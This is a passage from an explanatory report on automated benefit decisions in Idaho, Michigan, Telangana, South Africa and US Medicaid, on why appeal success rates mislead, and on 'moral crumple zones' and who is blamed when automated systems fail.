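Citron also thought that courts should apply the *Mathews* test differently to software. An expert paid to examine a program over one person's benefits may find a fault that the agency can then correct for everybody, so the value of the safeguard is much greater than one claimant's loss.

### Idaho's budget tool

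Idaho's health department pays for services that let about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in institutions. Around 2011 it introduced a new formula for their annual budgets, and some people's funding fell by as much as 42 per cent. When they asked how the state had calculated the new figures, it refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in 2012.

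The formula turned out to be simple. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016), an assessor visited each person, filled in a six-page form about their needs and typed the answers into a computer. The software started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before making further adjustments.

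The problem was how the department had calculated those amounts. It began with 3,512 participants' records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. One of the remaining records showed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. The department argued that this was still enough for a statistically significant result. Judge B. Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control. A sample large enough for statistical significance can also be unrepresentative, and the department's own analyst found that the data under-represented one region of the state.

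The department itself estimated that the tool would give 10 to 15 per cent of participants, or hundreds of people, too little. It noted that the average participant spent less than their budget, but this did not help those who needed more. It had never checked how many people's budgets were too small.

People therefore depended on the appeals process. Staff once reconsidered budgets on request and raised 62 per cent of those they looked at, but the department abolished this process. It left only an informal review by one of two programme managers, who could increase a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the statute nor the department's regulations defined this phrase, and the managers did not tell people why they had refused an increase.

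A claimant could go on to a hearing, but the hearing officer had no authority to change a budget and could only send the case back. Richard Eppink, the ACLU's lawyer, said reviewers would look at a result and say it was beyond their "authority" and "expertise" to question it. This is one side's account, but the court's description of the hearing officers' powers supports the part about authority.

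Claimants also had to argue without the most important document, a 20-page booklet that the assessor used to work out two of the scores behind each budget. The assessor copied numbers by hand from page to page, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let people look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing, so a claimant who spotted a wrongly copied number could not show it to the person deciding the case. The booklet's publisher said that allowing copies would reduce its sales and let people prepare their answers.

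Many participants could not have managed an appeal anyway. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for them, said most of her clients could not read the notice. There were 859 people with no legal guardian who did not live with a close relative. When asked how the department made sure such a person's appeal was filed if nobody volunteered to help, programme manager Jean Christensen answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

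In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, in breach of the Constitution. He gave the department 90 days to produce four plans:

- to let participants see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in an appeal
- to find each participant a suitable helper before confirming a cut
- to define "health and safety" and say what evidence would satisfy it
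- to improve the tool and test it regularly.

The judge dismissed a claim that the budget limits were discriminatory on their face against the claimants, and declined to rule that any cut made for budgetary reasons would put them at risk of ending up in an institution.

The two sides had already agreed that participants and the public could inspect the budget formula. They then agreed to design a new tool with an outside consultant, which might take two years, according to *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*. Seven years after the ruling, they were disputing access to another secret document. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2023) records that the owner of the proposed new assessment refused to give participants its user's manual "under any circumstances", even though it sold the manual on its website. The department argued that people would not need the manual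 because the new budget notice would show every rating and the scoring key. Such a notice would give claimants far more than they received in 2011. The participants' lawyers still wanted the manual for anyone whose budget fell, and the court refused to make a general order against releasing it.

During the litigation, an injunction restored the original claimants' budgets to their level before July 2011, and the court later extended it to everyone in the programme. The injunction may have been the most valuable part of the case for the people affected.

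### Michigan's fraud accusations

Some people in Michigan first learned that the state had found them guilty of fraud when their tax refund failed to arrive. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using software called MiDAS in October 2013 and let it decide fraud cases without human involvement until August 2015.

MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. If the two differed, it could spread a quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks, much as Robodebt did with longer periods.

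The system sent the person a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had deliberately given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could by default be found to have committed fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. People had 30 days to appeal, so those who found out from a missing refund were often too late. A clerk who told them nothing could be done may have been stating the rule correctly.

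*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, by Brown, Richardson and colleagues, puts the number of accusations at roughly 48,000, five times as many as under the previous system. The agency later re-examined 22,427 of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, were wrong.

A fuller review in 2017 found lower error rates than the 93 per cent often quoted for the whole system. It found mistakes in 85 per cent of 40,195 computer-only findings and in 44 per cent of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part. Human involvement may have reduced errors, although staff may also have handled different kinds of cases. Even so, staff wrongly accused thousands of people.

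The agency carried out much of this review because of a federal lawsuit, which it settled in early 2017. It refunded about $21 million, but some of the people it had accused had already gone bankrupt. Others sued in state court for the harm the accusations had done. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. The state settled for $20 million that October, by which time people accused in the system's first months had waited nearly nine years.

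### A rickshaw puller's car

The Indian state of Telangana gives poor families cards that entitle them to subsidised food, unless they own a car. Its Samagra Vedika system matches details such as names and addresses to link records from different departments into profiles of residents.

In 2024 Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi reported for Al Jazeera that the system had listed Bismillah Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, as a car owner, apparently because it had matched him to a man called Syed Hyder Ali. Bee's family lost its subsidised food while her husband was dying of cancer. She went from office to office to explain that they had no car, but officials believed the record.

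She was in a difficult position because it is hard to prove that one does not own something. A payslip can show what a person earned, but no ordinary document shows that a family has never had a car. An official could have settled the question by visiting the house, or by comparing the full name and address on the car's registration with hers.

The activist S.Q. Masood took the cancellations to India's Supreme Court. In April 2022 the court ordered the state to verify in person the roughly 1.9 million cards it had cancelled since 2016. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 applications for re-verification and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent. The software did not cause all of the cancellations, and some families had probably become ineligible for other reasons. But the order made officials check the records against the households themselves, which nobody had done for Bee when she complained.

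### An appeal that repeats the check

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to working-age adults with little or no income, who apply online. Software looks for applicants in government databases and checks their bank accounts every month. Anyone who has received more than R624 that month is refused.

Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, found that the bank check took no account of why money had arrived. Suppose a woman's brother sent her R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The software would have counted it as her income and refused the grant. The rules did not let her submit new evidence on appeal, so she could not have shown the reviewer what the money was for. The state conceded in court that the appeals process was too narrow.

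Both sides also accepted that the government databases were unreliable. They could list people as students, taxpayers or recipients of unemployment insurance long after this had stopped being true. Judge Twala thought it absurd to make applicants responsible for updating the government's own records. In January 2025 he held that the database and bank checks were unfair and unreasonable. According to Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), his ruling also required the government to accept new evidence in appeals.

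The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reports in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* that the state's counsel, Herman van Eeden, accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected. He argued that, with about 15 million people on the system, human handling would lead to "administrative paralysis".

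The point about scale is serious. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Jason Brickhill, counsel for the organisations that brought the case, told the court that there were a million appeals a month and that 99 per cent failed. If staff spent only ten minutes on the evidence in each, the agency would need about 1,000 people working on it full time. But the volume is also a reason to fix the databases and the bank check, since fewer wrong refusals would mean fewer appeals.

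Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had not ruled by 25 November. About eight million people currently receive the SRD grant.

### Why appeal success rates mislead

An agency might cite a 99 per cent refusal rate as proof that its decisions are sound, while Brickhill called it "a massive red flag". The rate alone does not show which reading is right, because it depends on who appeals and what the reviewer can do.

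Suppose software cuts the benefits of 1,000 people and is wrong about 200 of them. Only 50 people appeal.

| | Wrongly cut | Correctly cut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| People who appeal | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Successful appeals if the reviewer looks at all the evidence | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Successful appeals if the reviewer checks only that the software ran | 0 | 0 | 0 |

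The software is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, but 80 per cent of appeals succeed with the first reviewer and none with the second. Neither success rate includes the 160 people who were wrongly cut and did not appeal.

Idaho's figures show a similar gap. Staff raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered, but the department thought the tool gave too little to 10 to 15 per cent of all participants. Both figures could be roughly right if the people who asked for reconsideration were mostly those with the worst budgets. They probably also had more help than average, since few participants could appeal alone.

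Appeals seem fairly common in South Africa, so weak cases may make up a larger share of them. But the applicants there cited a 2021 research estimate that the system was falsely rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. If the true number is close to that, a 1 per cent success rate is better evidence of how the appeals work than of whether the original decisions were right. The small number of successful appeals in Arkansas may also be poor evidence about the original decisions, because hearing officers there would not question the algorithm's result.

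To measure how often a system is wrong, an agency would need to have reviewers check a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody appealed. The reviewers would need to be able to see new evidence and disagree with the software. Michigan's unemployment agency came closer to this than the others because it reviewed past findings without waiting for each person to complain.

### Correcting one case or the whole system

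Some remedies work well for the few people who can find them. KFF Health News' *Florida’s Deloitte-Run Computer System Cut Off New Moms Entitled to Medicaid* reports that Mandi Rokx received a letter saying she would lose her coverage when her baby was three months old, although state law entitled her to 12 months. She got it back with help from the Florida Health Justice Project, whose lawyers can often have coverage restored by contacting the state agency's general counsel directly. KFF Health News noted that most Floridians do not know about this route. Restoring one mother's coverage this way would also not help the next mother unless the general counsel had the software checked.

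A correction can also come too late to help the claimant. DiJuana Davis, a mother of five in Nashville, lost her family's Medicaid in 2019 when Tennessee introduced a new eligibility system. Her hospital cancelled two operations, one of them to prevent pregnancy. Pradhan and Liss report in *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors* that the state had merged her records with another family's while moving them to the new system, and that an official also blamed a worker's typing error from 2017. Davis regained her coverage, but became pregnant before she could rebook the operations. She developed pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication, and doctors had to induce labour.

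Davis and others brought a class action, *A.M.C. v. Smith*. In August 2024 federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that Tennessee had violated federal law and the Constitution. He wrote that people entitled to Medicaid should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get it. Unlike an individual appeal, his ruling covered people who had none of these.

Advocates can sometimes get a system changed without going to court. In September 2024 mental health advocates warned Michigan's health department that its software was automatically enrolling some disabled people in Plan First, a limited scheme that covers family planning. The department asked Deloitte for a change, and since January 2025 the software has had to check for every other kind of coverage before it approves Plan First. This took about four months, compared with four years for the Tennessee lawsuit. The department maintains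 that it was not correcting an error. The change protected later applicants from that mistake, but it did not prevent Noon's denial in September 2025.

Changing the software does not by itself help people whom the old version harmed. Someone also has to find them, and it matters whether the agency or the claimant has to act first. Michigan's unemployment agency had the case files and could reopen the fraud findings itself. Telangana had received 491,899 applications for re-verification by July 2022, equal to about a quarter of the cards the Supreme Court had told it to check. Some of the other families had presumably moved, died or stopped needing the food. Others may have heard from an official years earlier that their record showed a car, and not known that it was worth asking again.

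## Moral crumple zones and who is blamed

Officials who work with automated systems may also take the blame when those systems fail. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) described people, usually the nearest operators, who are blamed for an automated system's failure although they had little control over how it behaved. The term compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which buckles in a crash to protect the driver, because they absorb blame that might otherwise damage confidence in the technology.

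### Three accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted. A relief valve had jammed open and was draining cooling water. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the indirect reading that operators relied on was wrong. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Two weeks later the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident but had kept the reactor running.

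Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action appeared to be wrong. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model, though not yet on this plane, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

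In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had switched off the car's built-in automatic braking. Soon afterwards the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

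These operators did make mistakes, and police believed that Vasquez had been streaming a television show. But Elish argues that they took more of the blame than their limited control justified. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft that software flies most of the time. The autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands over control with the notice its certificate specifies. If the pilot then fails to cope, only the pilot can officially be at fault, and the manufacturer can still describe the automation as reliable. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

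### Blame in both directions

In Elish's cases, the person nearest the system is blamed for its failure, whereas an official who says "computer says no" blames the system. Both can protect the people whose earlier decisions contributed to the outcome. A reader who learns that pilots crashed a plane may not ask why it still had faulty sensors, and a claimant who learns that a computer cut her care may not ask who chose the number of hours.

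Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for using a technology to obscure one's own moral responsibility and letting it stop others from demanding an account. The term fits a minister who commissions a system better than it fits a clerk, who may have no responsibility to hide.

An official can have control without attracting blame, or the reverse. The table gives an example of each combination among frontline staff, counting only blame from an employer, court or official inquiry.

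| | Someone in authority blamed staff | No known blame from anyone in authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff had control** | New Zealand: staff chose the recorded reason for refusing food grants, and the ministry said they had picked the wrong one | Poland: some counsellors made sure that homeless people landed in the profile with almost no help |
| **Staff had little or no control** | No confirmed case. The nearest is Serbia, where the ministry blamed a social worker for the loss of Mirjana's assistance | Arkansas: nurses could not change the hours, and claimants sued the department's director instead |

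The bottom-left cell is Elish's moral crumple zone. Mirjana's social worker belongs there only if the software did not let her disregard the funeral donation it had flagged as income. Social workers and the ministry disagree about whether such overrides were possible. If they were possible, she belongs in the cell above.

Control is also a matter of degree. Staff in New Zealand did choose the wrong code, but the form they used offered codes irrelevant to food. In Tennessee, an official said a worker's typing error contributed to DiJuana Davis's loss of Medicaid. Even if it did, someone else had designed the data transfer that merged her records with another family's.

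### One official, two audiences

An official might tell a claimant that the computer made the decision and still have to answer to her manager for it. This can happen because the claimant sees her reading from a screen, while her manager sees a log with her name on it.

For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years studying an agency in Wisconsin, observing 80 meetings and interviewing 20 staff. They write that caseworkers must use tools that reduce their discretion, yet are expected to take responsibility when automated decisions turn out badly for families. This closely matches Elish's description, but it is the researchers' interpretation. The staff they quote talk about frustration and extra work rather than punishment.

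The fieldwork shows how staff could become easy to blame. CANS, the tool that recommends a level of foster care and sets foster parents' pay, is based on a child's behaviour over the past 30 days. One child became severely depressed every holiday season, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide care. Staff raised the child's scores in advance because the tool had no way to record a crisis they knew was coming.

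Caseworkers also changed scores when residential centres were full, so that they could place a child in a group or foster home that was not equipped for the child's needs. If that child came to harm, the file would contain the caseworker's altered scores but perhaps no mention of the shortage of places. An investigator who relied on the file would probably blame the caseworker. A programme director at the agency rejected the idea that staff were gaming the algorithm, since "that would mean we are gaming all policy". In her view they were interpreting contradictory rules, as they always had, though a court might be less sympathetic.

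Saxena and Guha also recognised the opposite danger, that overworked staff may treat a tool as a safe default and stop feeling accountable for decisions. The agency tried to prevent this for another tool, 7ei, by having staff discuss its scores in meetings.

The best evidence for the two-audience idea comes from Serbia, where social workers told claimants that the system was responsible, while the ministry said the social workers were. But this evidence concerns social workers as a group. Confirming the idea would require knowing what one official told a claimant and how her employer later treated her over the same case.

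Formal investigations have mostly focused on senior officials. Arkansas claimants sued the director and other senior officials, and the Robodebt inquiries made their most serious findings against senior managers. But in New Zealand, Serbia and Tennessee, the agencies' own statements pointed to frontline staff. An agency has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, because it can correct one file if one worker made a mistake but may have to check thousands if the system is faulty.

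These cases include no clear public example of a frontline benefit official who was sued or disciplined for following a wrong output. Employers rarely publish disciplinary records, so this is weak evidence that it does not happen. The compliance officer who is suing over Robodebt alleges being pressured for objecting to income averaging, rather than for applying it.

### Adding a person to take responsibility

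Elish examined how people explain a failure afterwards. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, asked why organisations put a person beside the software. He calls a system "quasi-automated" if the person in it rubber-stamps the software's results. Many legal restrictions apply only when no human takes part, so adding such a person can free an organisation from those restrictions and also give it someone to hold liable.

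One of Wagner's examples is an algorithm that picks out airline passengers for border police to search. Officers may in theory ignore a match, but Wagner thinks this is very unlikely, partly because the police use the searches to test the algorithm, and partly because an EU border guard has an average of 12 seconds to assess a traveller. Officers are personally liable for mistakes, but Wagner found no framework for holding the software's developers liable. His account of how officers behave is plausible but not proven, since it relies partly on conversations with people who know the field.

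Wagner lists seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. A system is more likely to qualify if its human operators:

- have little time for each decision
- lack the relevant qualifications
- carry heavy legal liability if something goes wrong
- get little support with difficult work
- have to adapt to the system, rather than the reverse
- cannot see all the relevant information
- lack the authority to disagree, or hardly ever use it.

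Poland's profiling tool meets at least two of these criteria, because counsellors had very little time and hardly ever changed a profile. But nothing suggests that they were liable for accepting a wrong profile, since they had to justify their decision only when they changed one. Routine approval by an official can therefore make a decision look human without making anyone answer for it, which may be worse for a claimant than having a scapegoat.

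Wagner wants liability to match control, so that officials with little power carry little liability. He also rejects the assumption that either a person or a machine must be at fault, and points to European aviation, where a 2014 regulation calls for a "just culture" in which employers do not punish frontline staff for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but do not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. The approach could help benefits offices too. A New Zealand clerk who noticed that she had been choosing the wrong refusal code would have had less reason to keep quiet, and the ministry might have found the problem thousands of refusals earlier.

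### Whether the idea fits mass errors

Elish's examples of moral crumple zones were sudden, widely reported accidents, whereas a faulty benefits system usually does its damage slowly, in thousands of separate cases. She contrasts her examples with Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine could deliver a dose while indicating that it had not, and the technician would then give another. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. The Therac-25 technicians also had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain.

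The Arkansas case was more like Therac-25 than Three Mile Island because the nurses could not see the coding fault, which came to light gradually. Child welfare is a more likely setting for a moral crumple zone because a child's death is sudden and public. Saxena and Guha note that agencies face severe criticism both for removing children and for failing to protect them.

In several mass errors, claimants took the blame. Michigan used software that falsely identified thousands of people as having committed fraud, and under Robodebt, Australia's government demanded money from people who did not owe it. These claimants could be called the crumple zone, since Elish does not restrict the term to operators and also applies it to human drivers who collided with Google's self-driving cars, often from behind. In its reports, Google attributed nearly all the collisions to the human drivers, but Elish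 suggests that its cars may have driven more cautiously than other drivers expected.

After a plane crash, everyone knows that something has failed and wants to know who caused it. In Michigan, however, the failure was the accusation itself, which made the software appear to be working well. A fairer accident investigation would not have helped people whose cases nobody recognised as accidents. They needed someone to check the evidence before the state accused them.

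The British Post Office scandal shows that a mass error can also ruin the people who operate a system. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local branches, of offences such as theft and false accounting because Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, showed money missing. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions. Horizon kept accounts and did not decide anyone's benefits, so this was not a case of "computer says no". But the subpostmasters were contractors who served the public and had little control over the software. They took the blame for years, although there was no single accident.

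The scandal suggests that blame depends less on publicity than on whether the records tie an error to one person. A shortfall in a branch's accounts pointed directly to whoever ran the branch. A child's altered CANS scores likewise point to a caseworker, whereas a benefit that is £80 too low does not point to the clerk who answers the phone.

### Whom observers blame

Several experiments have tested how people divide blame between humans and machines. Awad and colleagues (2020) ran five studies in which people read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first, and each could be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and, in most of the studies, how much each had caused the death.

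When only one driver, human or machine, made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame. When both did, the human got more than the machine. The gap was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, which recruited 786 and 382 participants online, but only 2.6 points in the last, which used realistic newspaper articles and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The tendency to blame the human more therefore seems real, but it may be very small among the general public.

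A different comparison in the first study supports Elish more strongly. When both drivers failed, a machine as main driver received a blame score of 57 if a human was monitoring it and 68 if another machine was. The machine behaved identically both times, so the human's presence reduced its blame. The final study did not repeat this comparison.

A caseworker who accepts a wrong output is in a similar position to the human monitor, since both she and the software have made a mistake. If she overrides a correct output, only she has made one. An official who expects observers to reason this way has a motive to leave outputs unchanged.

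Experiments suggest that public officials may not escape blame by attributing decisions to the system. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison.

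The first study combined two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Compared with a judge who had decided alone, participants put more blame on a judge who had followed the algorithm, by about 9 per cent of the scale, and on one who had rejected its advice, by about 6 per cent. The difference between following and rejecting the advice was not statistically significant, and advice from an algorithm had much the same effect as advice from the probation officer. In a second study of 1,423 people, neither increase was significant. Neither study found that following an algorithm protected the judge from blame.

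Some participants apparently thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had neglected the duty to use personal judgement, though Ozer and colleagues treat this explanation cautiously because the result was not very robust. Participants who trusted experts most were harsher on a judge who rejected the advice.

Real judges may nevertheless believe that an algorithm will protect them. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if the decision goes wrong. Officials may therefore be relying on software that does not shield them from blame very well.

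Two other experiments suggest that software can sometimes deflect blame from people. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, studied text conversations in which an AI system suggested replies. The study had 113 participants, all students, according to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*. Here the AI was the crumple zone that protected a human. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have given to the other person, Hohenstein told the National Science Foundation.

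*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment on whether people judge harm differently when an artificial agent causes it. The results suggest that decision-makers can escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. An earlier version of the paper (2021) also describes a 2018 experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people were strongly averse to delegating morally relevant tasks to algorithms. So people may dislike delegation to machines and still punish it less than delegation to people.

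These results are hard to combine because participants judged from different positions. Those in the driving and probation studies read about strangers, as a newspaper reader or a juror might. Hohenstein and Jung's participants judged someone they had just been talking to, which is closer to a claimant's view of a clerk. Blaming the computer might therefore work better with a claimant than with an inquiry, as the two-audience idea predicts. But a text conversation has much lower stakes than the loss of a benefit, and no experiment has compared the two audiences.

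The drivers and judges in these scenarios could also have acted differently, unlike an Arkansas nurse or a universal credit helpline clerk. A more useful study would describe a wrong benefit cut, vary whether the official could override it, and ask some participants to judge the official from the claimant's position and others from her manager's.

### Using blame to find the fault

*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) argues that institutions should treat blame directed at AI as a clue to what has gone wrong. It begins with a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, which provides private plans under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. In 2023, families of patients who had died alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that doctors had approved. They also alleged that the company knew 90 per cent of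 its denials were wrong and relied on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

UnitedHealth's reviewers are accountable for the denials if the company's account is right. But if the families are right, the reviewers were rubber stamps in Wagner's sense, and the company's defence would place them in Elish's moral crumple zone. To decide between the two accounts, a court could examine how long reviewers spent on each case and what happened to those who disagreed with the algorithm.

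Killoran and Park sort complaints about AI into three types. "I don't know how it works" suggests that a system needs better explanations. "The system wouldn't let me do otherwise" suggests that software has taken authority that people should have. A complaint that the system is unethical suggests that it has broken a shared moral rule. Killoran and Park argue for these categories but don't test them in an experiment, and nobody has shown that they reliably identify the cause of a failure.

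A benefits agency could still try the method on its own staff by recording each time an official says the system allowed no other outcome. Several such reports about the same screen would be a good reason to inspect it. The inspector would need to check both what the software permits and what staff believe it permits.
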